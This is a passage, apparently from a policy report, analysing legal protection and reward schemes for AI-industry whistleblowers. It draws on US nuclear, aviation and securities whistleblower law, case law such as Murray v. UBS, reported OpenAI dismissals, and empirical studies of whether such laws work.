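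A similar dispute began in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesny. They had allegedly given sensitive details to an outside AI testing group, according to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026). 24 Chasa's *OpenAI защити решението да уволни трима изследователи по безопасността на изкуствения интелект* reports that the three had written to board members and the company's safety committees, urging OpenAI to stop developing models that would be harder to monitor and control. They deny being the source of a news article about the safety of OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three described in their published letter.

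The dismissals came days after a New York Times investigation reported that managers had ignored staff warnings, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Новий скандал в OpenAI*. The timing suggests a connection but proves little. If the three wrote to the board only after losing their jobs, their letter cannot have caused the dismissals.

### Limiting the damage a report can do

Employers fear that a protected report could permanently destroy a trade secret. *AI in Litigation*, by Collier, Glenn and Swart, describes *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, in which a woman claimed that OpenAI had misused trade secrets she had typed into ChatGPT. The court dismissed the claim because she had voluntarily given the information to OpenAI, which had no duty to keep it confidential. The case is a weaker guide to leaks by employees because the owner herself disclosed the information, but no court can restore a secret once an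 employee's leak has made it generally known.

Limiting who can receive a report addresses much of the concern about exposing company secrets. Katyal argues that officials and lawyers are suitable recipients because the law or professional ethics binds them to secrecy. The US government already holds confidential drug trial data, patent applications and business records, and a company can seek compensation if officials disclose its secrets. Katyal adds that whistleblowers' immunity may need to cover outside experts who help examine the evidence. For AI, Congress could let an agency appoint testing organisations that accept the same duty of secrecy. Staff now risk their jobs by consulting outside experts, and this would give them a lawful way to do so.

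Drafters can also require secure delivery and limit a report to the information reasonably needed to show the problem. A fair limit would withdraw protection only for material that the employee had no plausible reason to include. Under a strict limit, she could lose all protection over one unnecessary page.

US law gives people who go public much less protection. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors lost their jobs after giving a Seattle newspaper information about the company's financial controls. A federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports to the recipients it lists, which do not include the press. A few decisions have protected disclosures to the press. In *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982), a federal court in Kansas held that workplace safety law protected a worker who had spoken to a reporter about hazards at his site.

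Federal employees have more freedom to go to the press, but not where a law specifically prohibits the disclosure. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals on overnight flights despite a hijacking warning. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) because only an agency regulation prohibited the disclosure. If Congress used the same exception for AI workers, it would need to specify whether trade secret law counts as a prohibition. Otherwise companies could use trade secret law to block most public warnings.

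An AI statute could protect public disclosure on two conditions. The worker would first have to report to an authority, except in an emergency, as the EU Directive broadly requires. She would also have to withhold model weights, working attack methods and customers' data. For example, she could then tell a newspaper that seven of ten attempts to bypass the safeguards succeeded, but she could not publish the prompts.

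### What the engineer could hand over

The San Francisco engineer should see her own lawyer first. The table applies if she suspects a violation, none of the material is classified or export-controlled, and she already has access to it through her work.

| Material | Her lawyer | State attorney general or federal agency | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own summary of the results | Yes | Yes | No protection |
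| Logs of the few tests behind her warning | Yes, only those logs | Yes, preferably through her lawyer | No protection |
| Emails showing that her manager saw the results | Yes, if relevant | Yes, if relevant | No protection |
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Describe them first | On request, through a secure channel | Never |
| Customers' conversations | Avoid; remove names if essential | Avoid; remove names if essential | Never |
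| Messages with the company's lawyers | No; ask her lawyer before copying any | No | No |
| Model weights or training code | No | No | Never |

If her lawyer finds no plausible violation, the immunity probably won't cover the logs. She could still write a summary without trade secrets, giving the kind of harm, the number of successful attempts and the names of the managers who saw the results. She would not need the immunity for that, but her nondisclosure agreement might still cover the summary unless SB 53 or section 4712 protects the report.

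She should not use a public chatbot to draft the summary. Pasting her logs into one would give them to another company before she had reported anything.

The contractor can use the immunity on the same terms. It would not stop the staffing firm from dismissing him, so he has even more reason to let his lawyer send the summary without his name.

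## Proving retaliation and getting a remedy: the nuclear and aviation model

An employee who sends the right evidence to the right office can still lose her job, and she then has to show that her report was part of the reason. Most modern US safety statutes use much the same procedure for these disputes, including Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act for nuclear workers and AIR21 for aviation workers. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows AIR21's rules on proof, and the main Senate AI bill, S. 1792, would put AI workers through AIR21's complaint process. The record of these laws is therefore a fair guide to how that bill might work.

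### From the complaint to an order

A dismissed worker first complains to the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. OSHA must drop the case if she offers no initial evidence that her report contributed to the dismissal, or if the employer can already prove its defence. If she wins, the department orders the employer to reinstate her with back pay, and it can add damages and legal costs. In aviation cases, according to an OSHA fact sheet, either side can ask for a full hearing before one of the department's administrative law judges. The loser can then appeal to the department's review board and then to a federal appeals court.

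The *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* and the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, as published by OSHA, differ in several ways that matter to a drafter.

| Step | Section 211 (nuclear) | AIR21 (aviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | 180 days | 90 days |
| Time the law allows for the investigation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Temporary reinstatement | After a hearing and a recommended decision for the worker | As soon as investigators find reasonable cause |
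| Move to a federal trial court | After one year without a final decision | Not available |
| Cost of a frivolous complaint | None specified | Up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees |

Nuclear workers had only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint until Congress extended the deadline in 1992. A short deadline keeps evidence fresh, but a worker who is looking for a new job and a lawyer can easily miss it.

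AIR21's temporary reinstatement looks like the most valuable term in either statute, because the worker can return while the employer appeals. But the clauses that let the Labor Department and the worker enforce an order in court refer only to final orders. Whistleblower Network News has called for an amendment to fix this. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a divided federal appeals court refused to enforce a temporary order in a case under Sarbanes-Oxley, which follows the same rules. S. 1792 should state that courts can enforce temporary orders too.

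Employers can reasonably object to these orders when the job involves secrets. An AI developer that believes a tester leaked its methods would have to let her back into its systems before any judge had heard the case. The department could address this by letting the company pay her salary instead of bringing her back to work.

Both statutes mainly protect reports of violations, a limit that matters less in these heavily regulated industries than it would at an AI developer.

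### What each side must prove

Suppose a tester reports a failed safeguard, and a month later her employer dismisses her, citing three missed deadlines. She must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. She can point to the timing, emails about her report, and colleagues who missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs.

If she succeeds, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This standard has no official percentage, but it is well above "more likely than not" and below the criminal standard. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the tester over the deadlines alone, the company would lose, though 60% would be enough in an ordinary civil case. According to the Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, a company that meets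 the standard in a nuclear case owes the worker nothing, even though she has proved a violation.

Trevor Murray's case against the Swiss bank UBS resolved one question about these burdens and raised another. Murray wrote research for investors on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports, which SEC rules required to be independent. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him. UBS fired Murray in early 2012, about a month after he raised the problem with his supervisor a second time.

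A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, according to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). A worker does not have to show that the employer was hostile. The employer's defence depends on whether it would have treated an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing in the same way. An AI company that dismisses a tester because her reports keep delaying launches has therefore retaliated, even if her manager likes her.

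In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit then threw out the verdict again, by two votes to one. The trial judge had told the jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. The majority held that the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The report affected how the dismissal happened, but may have played no part in the decision.

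Murray lost the jury's $903,300 award, and Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he also lost $1.77 million for legal bills. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). That left him with no award almost 14 years after his dismissal, although he had won before a jury and the Supreme Court.

Other appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have used the looser wording that the New York court rejected. None of them had considered it as a jury instruction, so the disagreement may be narrower than it looks. Congress could settle it for AI workers by copying the statute for federal employees, which lets a worker show a contributing factor by proving only that the official who punished her knew about the report and acted within a reasonable time afterwards.

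### The dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Sam Altman had announced in October 2025, according to TechSpot. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she disputes.

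Public information fits either account. The short interval between her objections and her dismissal would help her show a contributing factor, but a colleague's complaint in the same period could explain the timing just as well. A court would need records that outsiders do not have:

- the date of the colleague's complaint, and whether anyone prompted it;
- the names of the people who decided to dismiss her, and what they knew about her objections;
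- the company's treatment of other managers who faced similar accusations.

OpenAI would have a strong defence if the investigators had never heard of her objections, but evidence that the company had only warned other managers for the same conduct would give her a strong case.

She would also have to show that her objections were protected disclosures, and if they were not, a court might never reach the question of cause. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not protect employees for opposing a lawful product, and sexual content for adults is far from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. She would have a much better claim if she had reported a reasonable belief that the feature would break a law, such as one protecting children.

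### How complaints end

The table totals OSHA's yearly figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. "Moved to court" means the worker left the department's process to sue, which AIR21 does not allow.

| Outcome | Aviation | Nuclear | Sarbanes-Oxley | All statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 13 (3%) | 2 (1%) | 9 (1%) | 203 (1%) |
| Settled | 81 (17%) | 43 (27%) | 156 (19%) | 4,570 (24%) |
| Dismissed | 330 (68%) | 91 (57%) | 466 (58%) | 10,808 (57%) |
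| Withdrawn | 60 (12%) | 17 (11%) | 83 (10%) | 3,097 (16%) |
| Moved to court | 0 | 6 (4%) | 89 (11%) | 325 (2%) |
| Total | 484 | 159 | 803 | 19,003 |

Investigators upheld about one aviation complaint in 37. Settlements are far more common, and some may have paid workers well, but the figures do not include the amounts. They also do not show how many dismissed complaints were weak, late or outside the statute. A worker whose complaint OSHA dismisses can still ask for a hearing, so some of the 330 aviation workers may have won later.

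There is independent evidence that some investigations were poor. The Department of Labor OIG (2021), the department's internal watchdog, audited the OSHA region that includes California and found that 96% of the investigations it sampled were incomplete and 88% had missed the legal deadline, by an average of 634 days. The sample was small, at 75 cases, according to FEDweek. For a complaint with a 60-day limit, an overrun of that length would mean the investigation alone took almost 23 months.

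Nationally, the average investigation took 279 days in March 2020, up from 150 in 2010, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2020). The backlog has since improved. OSHA reports that its open cases averaged 151 days old in fiscal year 2025, down from 187 a year earlier, although the age of open cases is not the same as the time finished cases took.

The improvement may not last, since OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2026 while its caseload stayed high. OSHA's 2027 budget request would move enforcement of every whistleblower statute except the workplace safety one, along with 38 posts, to a new Office of Civil Rights. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey notes in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* that the department has not explained how the new office would work. If Congress passed S. 1792 and the transfer went ahead, AI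 complaints would probably go to that office. An AI worker could at least sue after 180 days, which an aviation worker cannot do.

### What regulators add

Nuclear and aviation workers have protections beyond lawsuits. The Labor Department must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about every complaint filed under section 211. The Commission may not delay acting on a serious hazard because a retaliation case is pending. If the department finds no retaliation, the Commission must disregard that finding when it judges the hazard, so an engineer can lose her employment case and still get the reactor fixed.

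The Commission also has its own rules against retaliation and can fine an operator or suspend its licence for breaking them. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.71.9 Employee protection* reproduces one such rule, which bars any employment agreement or settlement from discouraging staff from giving information to the Commission. An employer can still pay a worker to end her lawsuit, but not to keep a hazard from the Commission.

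Since 1996 the Commission has also had a policy that operators should maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff can raise concerns without fear of punishment. The policy is not binding, but the Commission can impose similar terms on a particular plant by order.

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine a company that defies a final order under AIR21. The agency also supports a reporting system, largely separate from lawsuits, in which pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA normally waives a fine or suspension for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not stop an airline from dismissing the person.

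### Millstone and Boeing

Section 211 was in force when George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, raised a concern in 1992. The plant routinely moved all of a reactor's hot fuel into a cooling pool during refuelling, although its safety analysis treated this as exceptional. Managers delayed acting on his concern, and he eventually went to the Commission, whose staff had known about the practice for years. Galatis said that he was harassed at work. The Commission had fined the plant's owner $100,000 in 1993 for harassing another engineer, but the fine evidently did little to change the owner's behavior.

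Stronger action followed only after the case became public. All three reactors were offline by the spring of 1996. Before the owner could restart them, the Commission required it to bring in an independent party to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. Two reactors restarted, in 1998 and 1999, and the third never did. The long shutdown cost the owner far more than any retaliation award could have.

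AIR21 was already in force in 2018, when Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled Boeing's 737 MAX, urged the head of the programme to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Two of the aircraft crashed within the next year, killing 346 people. Investigators mainly blamed flight control software, so stopping the factory might not have saved anyone. But Pierson's experience points to a limit of the model, which is that a law against retaliation does not oblige managers to act on a warning.

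John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's plant in South Carolina, filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017 alleging that the company had retaliated against him for reporting defects. OSHA sided with Boeing, and he appealed. He died by suicide in March 2024, more than seven years after filing the complaint and before lawyers had finished questioning him for the case. Weeks earlier, an expert panel had told the FAA that Boeing employees who check aircraft on the agency's behalf could still suffer retaliation through decisions on pay and furloughs.

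### What does not carry over to AI

An American AI developer needs no licence to train or release a model, so no US regulator can threaten to take one away. That threat finally made Millstone's owner act. In California, SB 53's million-dollar penalties do not apply to retaliation. An AI statute could copy the nuclear model's filing deadline, burdens of proof and temporary reinstatement almost word for word and still lack its most effective part, the threat of losing a licence.

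Congress could borrow some other parts of the nuclear and aviation model. It could require the Labor Department to send each AI complaint to a technical body, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and forbid that body to wait for the outcome of the employment case. However, the Center tests models in cooperation with developers and cannot order them to delay a release. Federal agencies could also write contracts that require developers to protect people who raise concerns, but this would reach only companies that want government work.

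Aviation's amnesty for pilots who report their own errors would not work well for AI employees. Pilots report because the FAA can suspend their licences and reporting spares them that penalty. An AI tester has no licence to lose and usually wants to report someone else's decision. Aviation's practice of sending reports to a neutral body, which removes names and publishes the lessons, would be easier to copy.

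### The engineer's back pay

Suppose the San Francisco engineer loses her job for making a protected report and wins her case after 18 months without work. At $300,000 a year, she has lost $450,000 in salary. Under a statute like section 211 or AIR21, she would recover that sum, possibly with damages for other losses. S. 1792 would double the back pay to $900,000.

Courts normally deduct what a worker earned elsewhere. If she found a job at the same salary after six months, her lost pay would fall to $150,000, or $300,000 when doubled.

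Even the full $900,000 is less than half of her $2 million in vested equity. It also leaves out the equity she would have earned during those 18 months, which would be another $450,000 if she received $300,000 a year in new shares. A court might include either sum in her damages if she could prove its value.

Her visa could reduce the award further, because the company could argue that she was unavailable for work after her 60-day deadline. In *Hoffman Plastic Compounds v. NLRB* (2002), the Supreme Court refused back pay to a worker who had never had permission to work in the United States. The engineer could reply that she had permission until the company unlawfully dismissed her. If the company won this argument, she would recover about $49,000, or $99,000 when doubled.

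Temporary reinstatement would help her more than a larger award if it came quickly. AIR21 gives OSHA investigators 60 days, the same as her visa deadline, so even if she complained on the day of her dismissal, an order that took the full 60 days would arrive just as the deadline expired.

The contractor would have a smaller claim and no equity to recover, but he might struggle to identify the right defendant. The developer ended his assignment, and the staffing firm could say it had no other work for him. Section 211 defines both nuclear licensees and their contractors as employers. An AI statute with a similar definition would help him claim against both companies.

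## Rewards, and the evidence on whether whistleblower laws work

Economists have studied both legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, mostly in cases of fraud against investors or the government, where a successful case recovers money. They have studied safety reports much less, and reports about AI hardly at all.

A whistleblower law can do good by bringing in more reports or better ones, or by making companies behave better because managers expect someone to report them. The evidence differs for each effect, and a law can achieve one without the others. For example, if a law doubles the number of reports but the extra ones are all mistaken, it only adds to officials' workload.

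### How a reward programme works

The SEC runs the best-known programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes the steps to an award:

1. The whistleblower gives the SEC original information voluntarily, before officials ask her about the subject.
2. The information leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions.
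3. The SEC collects money from the wrongdoer.
4. She claims an award, and the SEC grants 10% to 30% of what it has collected.

If the maximum award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC presumes she should get the full 30%. In larger cases it pays more for important information and for help during the investigation. It pays less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited unreasonably long to report it. In the 2025 fiscal year it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

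The SEC pays awards from a fund that it fills with penalties from people who broke securities law. A whistleblower is paid only after the SEC collects money in the case. In 2025, one whistleblower identified key witnesses and saved investigators significant time, but received nothing at first because the SEC had not yet collected anything. That year the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about one claimant in seven succeeded.

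The table uses figures from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | Penalties and repayments ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | $8.1 billion (about $3.6 billion adjusted) |
| 2025 | 27,000 | About $60 million | $17.9 billion (about $2.7 billion adjusted) |
| 2026 | 26,000 | About $158 million | $1.1 billion ($860 million adjusted) |

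The adjusted totals for 2025 and 2026 leave out sums that other legal actions had already covered. Awards went to 65 people in 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). One whistleblower received almost half of the 2023 total, so the yearly sums are a poor measure of what a typical claimant gets.

Reward programmes depend on an agency that is willing to impose fines, and awards usually come years after the tip. The SEC is now ordering far smaller penalties, so future awards will probably shrink too, even if the tips are just as good.

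### Do more people report?

The most cited evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 paper by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The False Claims Act offers rewards in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Judging by these percentages, health care supplied only about a ninth of the cases, so the 41% probably rests on ten whistleblowers or fewer. Health care staff may also see false bills more easily than a bank's staff see false accounts. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have been fired,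 pushed out or given significantly different duties.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of rewards more directly in a 2021 paper on more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits. Federal appeals courts had interpreted the Act differently, which made a reward easier to win in some parts of the country than in others. Whistleblowers filed more suits where rewards were easier to win. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between industries, because it compares suits brought under the same law over the same kinds of fraud.

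Laboratory experiments give similar results. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had participants play employees who could report a manager for breaking the law in a way that benefited the firm and harmed the public. Offering money made them significantly more likely to report. Because a laboratory cannot reproduce the loss of a career, this is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

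### What moved 30 whistleblowers

To study why people report wrongdoing, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work, which typically took 90 minutes to three hours. They give their results as ranges where some cases were unclear.

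| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the whistleblower's career | 17–30% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |

The figure for financial motives is weak evidence of whether rewards work, because hardly any of these people could have earned one. Beri and Baker count four who used a legal process that might have paid them. However, one of the four, John Barnett of Boeing, filed a retaliation complaint, which could have brought him compensation but not a reward, so the correct count is three.

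The sample has other limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only famous whistleblowers who succeeded in being heard. People who saw a fraud and said nothing don't appear on any list, so the sample cannot show what separates those who report from those who stay silent, although Beri and Baker tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who had kept quiet. Even a random sample of 30 would leave a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on either side of the retaliation figure.

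Motives are also hard to establish. Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act, and all of them said the prospect of money had not motivated the suit. Some may have described their motives too favorably. But many also thought their share was small for the years of disruption, which suggests that rewards often compensate people who would have spoken up anyway.

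### Are the reports any better?

Dey and colleagues found that suits were better on average in regions where rewards were easier to win. The Justice Department spent longer investigating suits in those regions, joined a larger share of them, and reached settlements in a larger share. If rewards mainly attracted opportunists, the suits there would have been worse.

Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde studied enforcement cases over false company accounts. Regulators opened proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved, and those cases ended in higher penalties and longer prison sentences. But whistleblowers may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would lead to longer sentences even without their help.

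The number of tips is a poor guide to their quality. The SEC attributes about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in 2025 to two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Without them, tips rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000, an increase of more than a third that the totals don't show. AI may make the counts even harder to interpret. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that, according to lawyers for whistleblowers, AI is causing a surge of tips, which they think may eventually yield compelling cases.

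Protection can also encourage false reports. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider ran an experiment in 2020 in which employees could report their employer and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. When employees could get protection simply by claiming to believe that the employer had broken the law, both true and false reports increased. Prosecutors could no longer trust the reports, so they had less reason to investigate, and employers were less deterred from breaking the law. Requiring some factual support reduced the problem.

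This is the best experimental argument for a reasonable belief standard over a pure good-faith one. It is limited evidence about AI developers, though, because participants who lie in an experiment risk nothing, while an AI tester who invents results leaves logs that her employer can check.

### Does misconduct fall?

In a 2017 paper, Wilde found that companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley became less likely to misreport their finances, and less aggressive in avoiding tax, than comparable companies. The improvement lasted at least two years. But a company may attract complaints when its conduct is at its worst and then improve for other reasons.

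Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied whether the threat of a report deters fraud even when nobody has made one. Some companies already faced a similar threat before the Dodd-Frank Act, because state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against state funds, including pension funds that held the companies' shares. They compared these companies with those for which the threat was new, before and after the Act, and estimated that it cut accounting fraud by 12% to 22% among the newly exposed companies.

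That is the best available estimate of deterrence, but like all such estimates, it relies on indirect signs because researchers cannot observe undetected fraud. Dodd-Frank also introduced rewards, protection against retaliation and a new SEC office together, so the estimate cannot separate their effects. Drafters should not expect the same effect from a bill that copies only the protection, as the main Senate AI bill does.

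### The shortage of evidence on safety

Almost all of these studies concern fraud, where regulators can estimate the loss, recover the money and compare outcomes across thousands of companies. When a safety report works, the accident does not happen, so there is no loss to measure.

The closest evidence concerns workplace safety. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found in another 2021 paper that employees filed more complaints about workplace hazards after their state raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. This supports the idea behind protection laws, that employees report more when they have less to lose. Whether such complaints prevent injuries depends on what inspectors then do. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones, and found that inspection cut injuries by 9.4%. Together,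 these results suggest that safety reports help when an inspector with power to act follows them up, but US regulators have no such inspectors for AI models.

One large reward has also been paid for reporting a safety problem. Congress created a reward programme for whistleblowers in the car industry in 2015, and in 2021 the road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall cars with faulty engines. The regulator could pay him because the law requires prompt recalls and sets fines for companies that delay. The award shows that rewards can work outside finance when a safety duty is backed by fines, but one award cannot show whether the programme has prevented crashes.

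### The case against rewards

A reward based on the penalty gives a whistleblower a reason to wait while the wrongdoing grows. The SEC cut awards for delay eight times in one year, which shows that this happens but does not suggest that it is common. Rewards could also attract baseless claims. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025.

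Rewards might also weaken moral motives, so that people who would have reported on principle start to consider whether the payment is large enough. Butler and colleagues found little sign of this in their experiment. Beri and Baker cite a review by Niklas Wallmeier as finding that the experiments conflict, but they conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks, which fits the evidence from the False Claims Act.

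Companies fear that staff will go straight to the government before managers can fix a problem. Crowell & Moring warns clients in *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026) that a new Justice Department scheme makes early outside reports more likely. Most people who win SEC awards had reported internally first, though this doesn't rule out a shift toward outside reporting among other employees. The SEC can raise an award for using internal channels, and if an employee writes to it within 120 days of reporting internally, it treats her report as made on the earlier date.

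The worry is worth taking seriously because internal reports seem useful. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports to companies' internal hotlines and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines. A programme that led employees to stop using these hotlines would do some harm.

British financial regulators rejected rewards in 2014, partly because they saw no evidence that money increased the number or quality of reports. Later research on the False Claims Act weakens that argument considerably. The remaining objections are mostly about design, and for AI safety the hardest design problem is finding the money to pay for rewards.

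### Paying for reports about AI

The main Senate bill offers no rewards. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress typically adds them when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. Without such standards, there are few fines from which to pay rewards.

Congress has been able to go further on export controls for AI chips, which already have rules and fines. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal exports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a whistleblower would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, from a fund financed by those fines. The bureau would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and the whistleblower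 would get updates every 30 days. Cleary Gottlieb notes that non-US citizens would qualify, which matters because the industry has so many foreign staff.

The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved it. On 11 June it was still awaiting a vote by the full House, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). It might have been included in the defence bill, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists three other chip bills in the Senate's version and does not mention this one. A lawyer should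 check the final text. Like S. 1792, the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

For the safety of AI models, a drafter has several ways to raise the money:

- **Fines first.** Congress could give developers safety duties with penalties and pay whistleblowers a share, as it did for cars. Beri and Baker suggest a share above the usual 10% to 30%, unless the fines are very large, because AI staff give up unusually lucrative careers.
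- **Fixed sums.** In October 2026 the Justice Department announced payments of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about health care and benefits fraud. Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026) reports that it will pay when prosecutors bring charges, without waiting for a large fine. The Treasury has committed $25 million. The scheme still requires a crime, but the funding does not depend on collecting penalties.
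- **Payment for a confirmed danger.** Software companies already pay outsiders who find security flaws, whether or not a flaw breaks a law. A public body could do the same for dangerous model behaviour once its own testers had reproduced it.

Only the last option would pay for reports of dangers that break no law. It is untested and would need a technical body with access to the model and a budget from Congress. Testers could be tempted to save a finding for the government instead of telling their team, so the rules should require them to report internally before they can be paid, unless the danger is urgent.

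Speed matters too. Whistleblowers who report tax cheats wait 11 years on average for their awards, according to Mondaq's *IRS Whistleblower Program Reform*.

### What the engineer could earn

The San Francisco engineer could not earn a reward, since the release breaks no law. Suppose instead that the company had skipped a test its safety framework promised, and California fined it the maximum of $1 million for one violation. SB 53 gives whistleblowers no share of the fine. If it paid 30%, she would receive $300,000, a year's salary. At the SEC's success rate of about one in seven, her expected award would be about $45,000 when she decided whether to report. The fine would have to be almost $7 million for a 30% award to replace her $2 million of equity.

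A programme copied directly from the SEC's might exclude AI safety testers. The SEC generally refuses awards to compliance and audit staff unless they first report internally and wait 120 days, on the theory that finding problems is already their job. Testers' work is much like that of compliance staff, and the model they had tested would be on sale long before the 120 days had passed. An AI law should state that testers qualify.

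The contractor would do better under a reward programme than under most laws that protect employees. The SEC pays for information whether or not the source works for the company, so he would not have to prove who his employer was. Because he has no equity to lose, he would also find a $300,000 award far more persuasive than she would.

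## Whether legal protection reduces the risks of frontier AI

For a protected report to prevent an AI accident, someone inside the company must notice the danger, recognise how serious it is and decide to report it. The report must then reach a person who understands the evidence, has power over the company and uses that power in time. A law against retaliation directly affects only the decision to report.

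### A calculation with invented numbers

The percentages in the table are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps succeeded, for a danger that would otherwise cause a serious accident.

| Step | No protection | Protection only | Protection and a capable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider notices the evidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The insider recognises the danger | 60% | 60% | 60% |
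| The insider reports it outside the company | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The report reaches someone who understands it | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| That person can make the company act | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| The action comes in time | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| **Accidents prevented** | **0.42%** | **0.84%** | **9.7%** |

When almost nobody can act on a report, legal protection for whistleblowers doubles the number of accidents prevented, but more than 99% still happen. A capable authority would prevent 4.8% of accidents without protection and 9.6% with it. The increase from protection is over 11 times as large with a capable authority as it is when almost nobody can act on a report.

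If the law provides only protection, the weakest step is power over the company. Raising it from 20% to 100% would multiply the result by 5, while persuading every insider to report would multiply it by 2.5.

Delays in reporting matter more for AI than for most wrongdoing. In the 30 cases Beri and Baker studied, at least 67% of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. A report made eight months after discovery can still stop a long-running fraud, but it would come long after an AI model's release.

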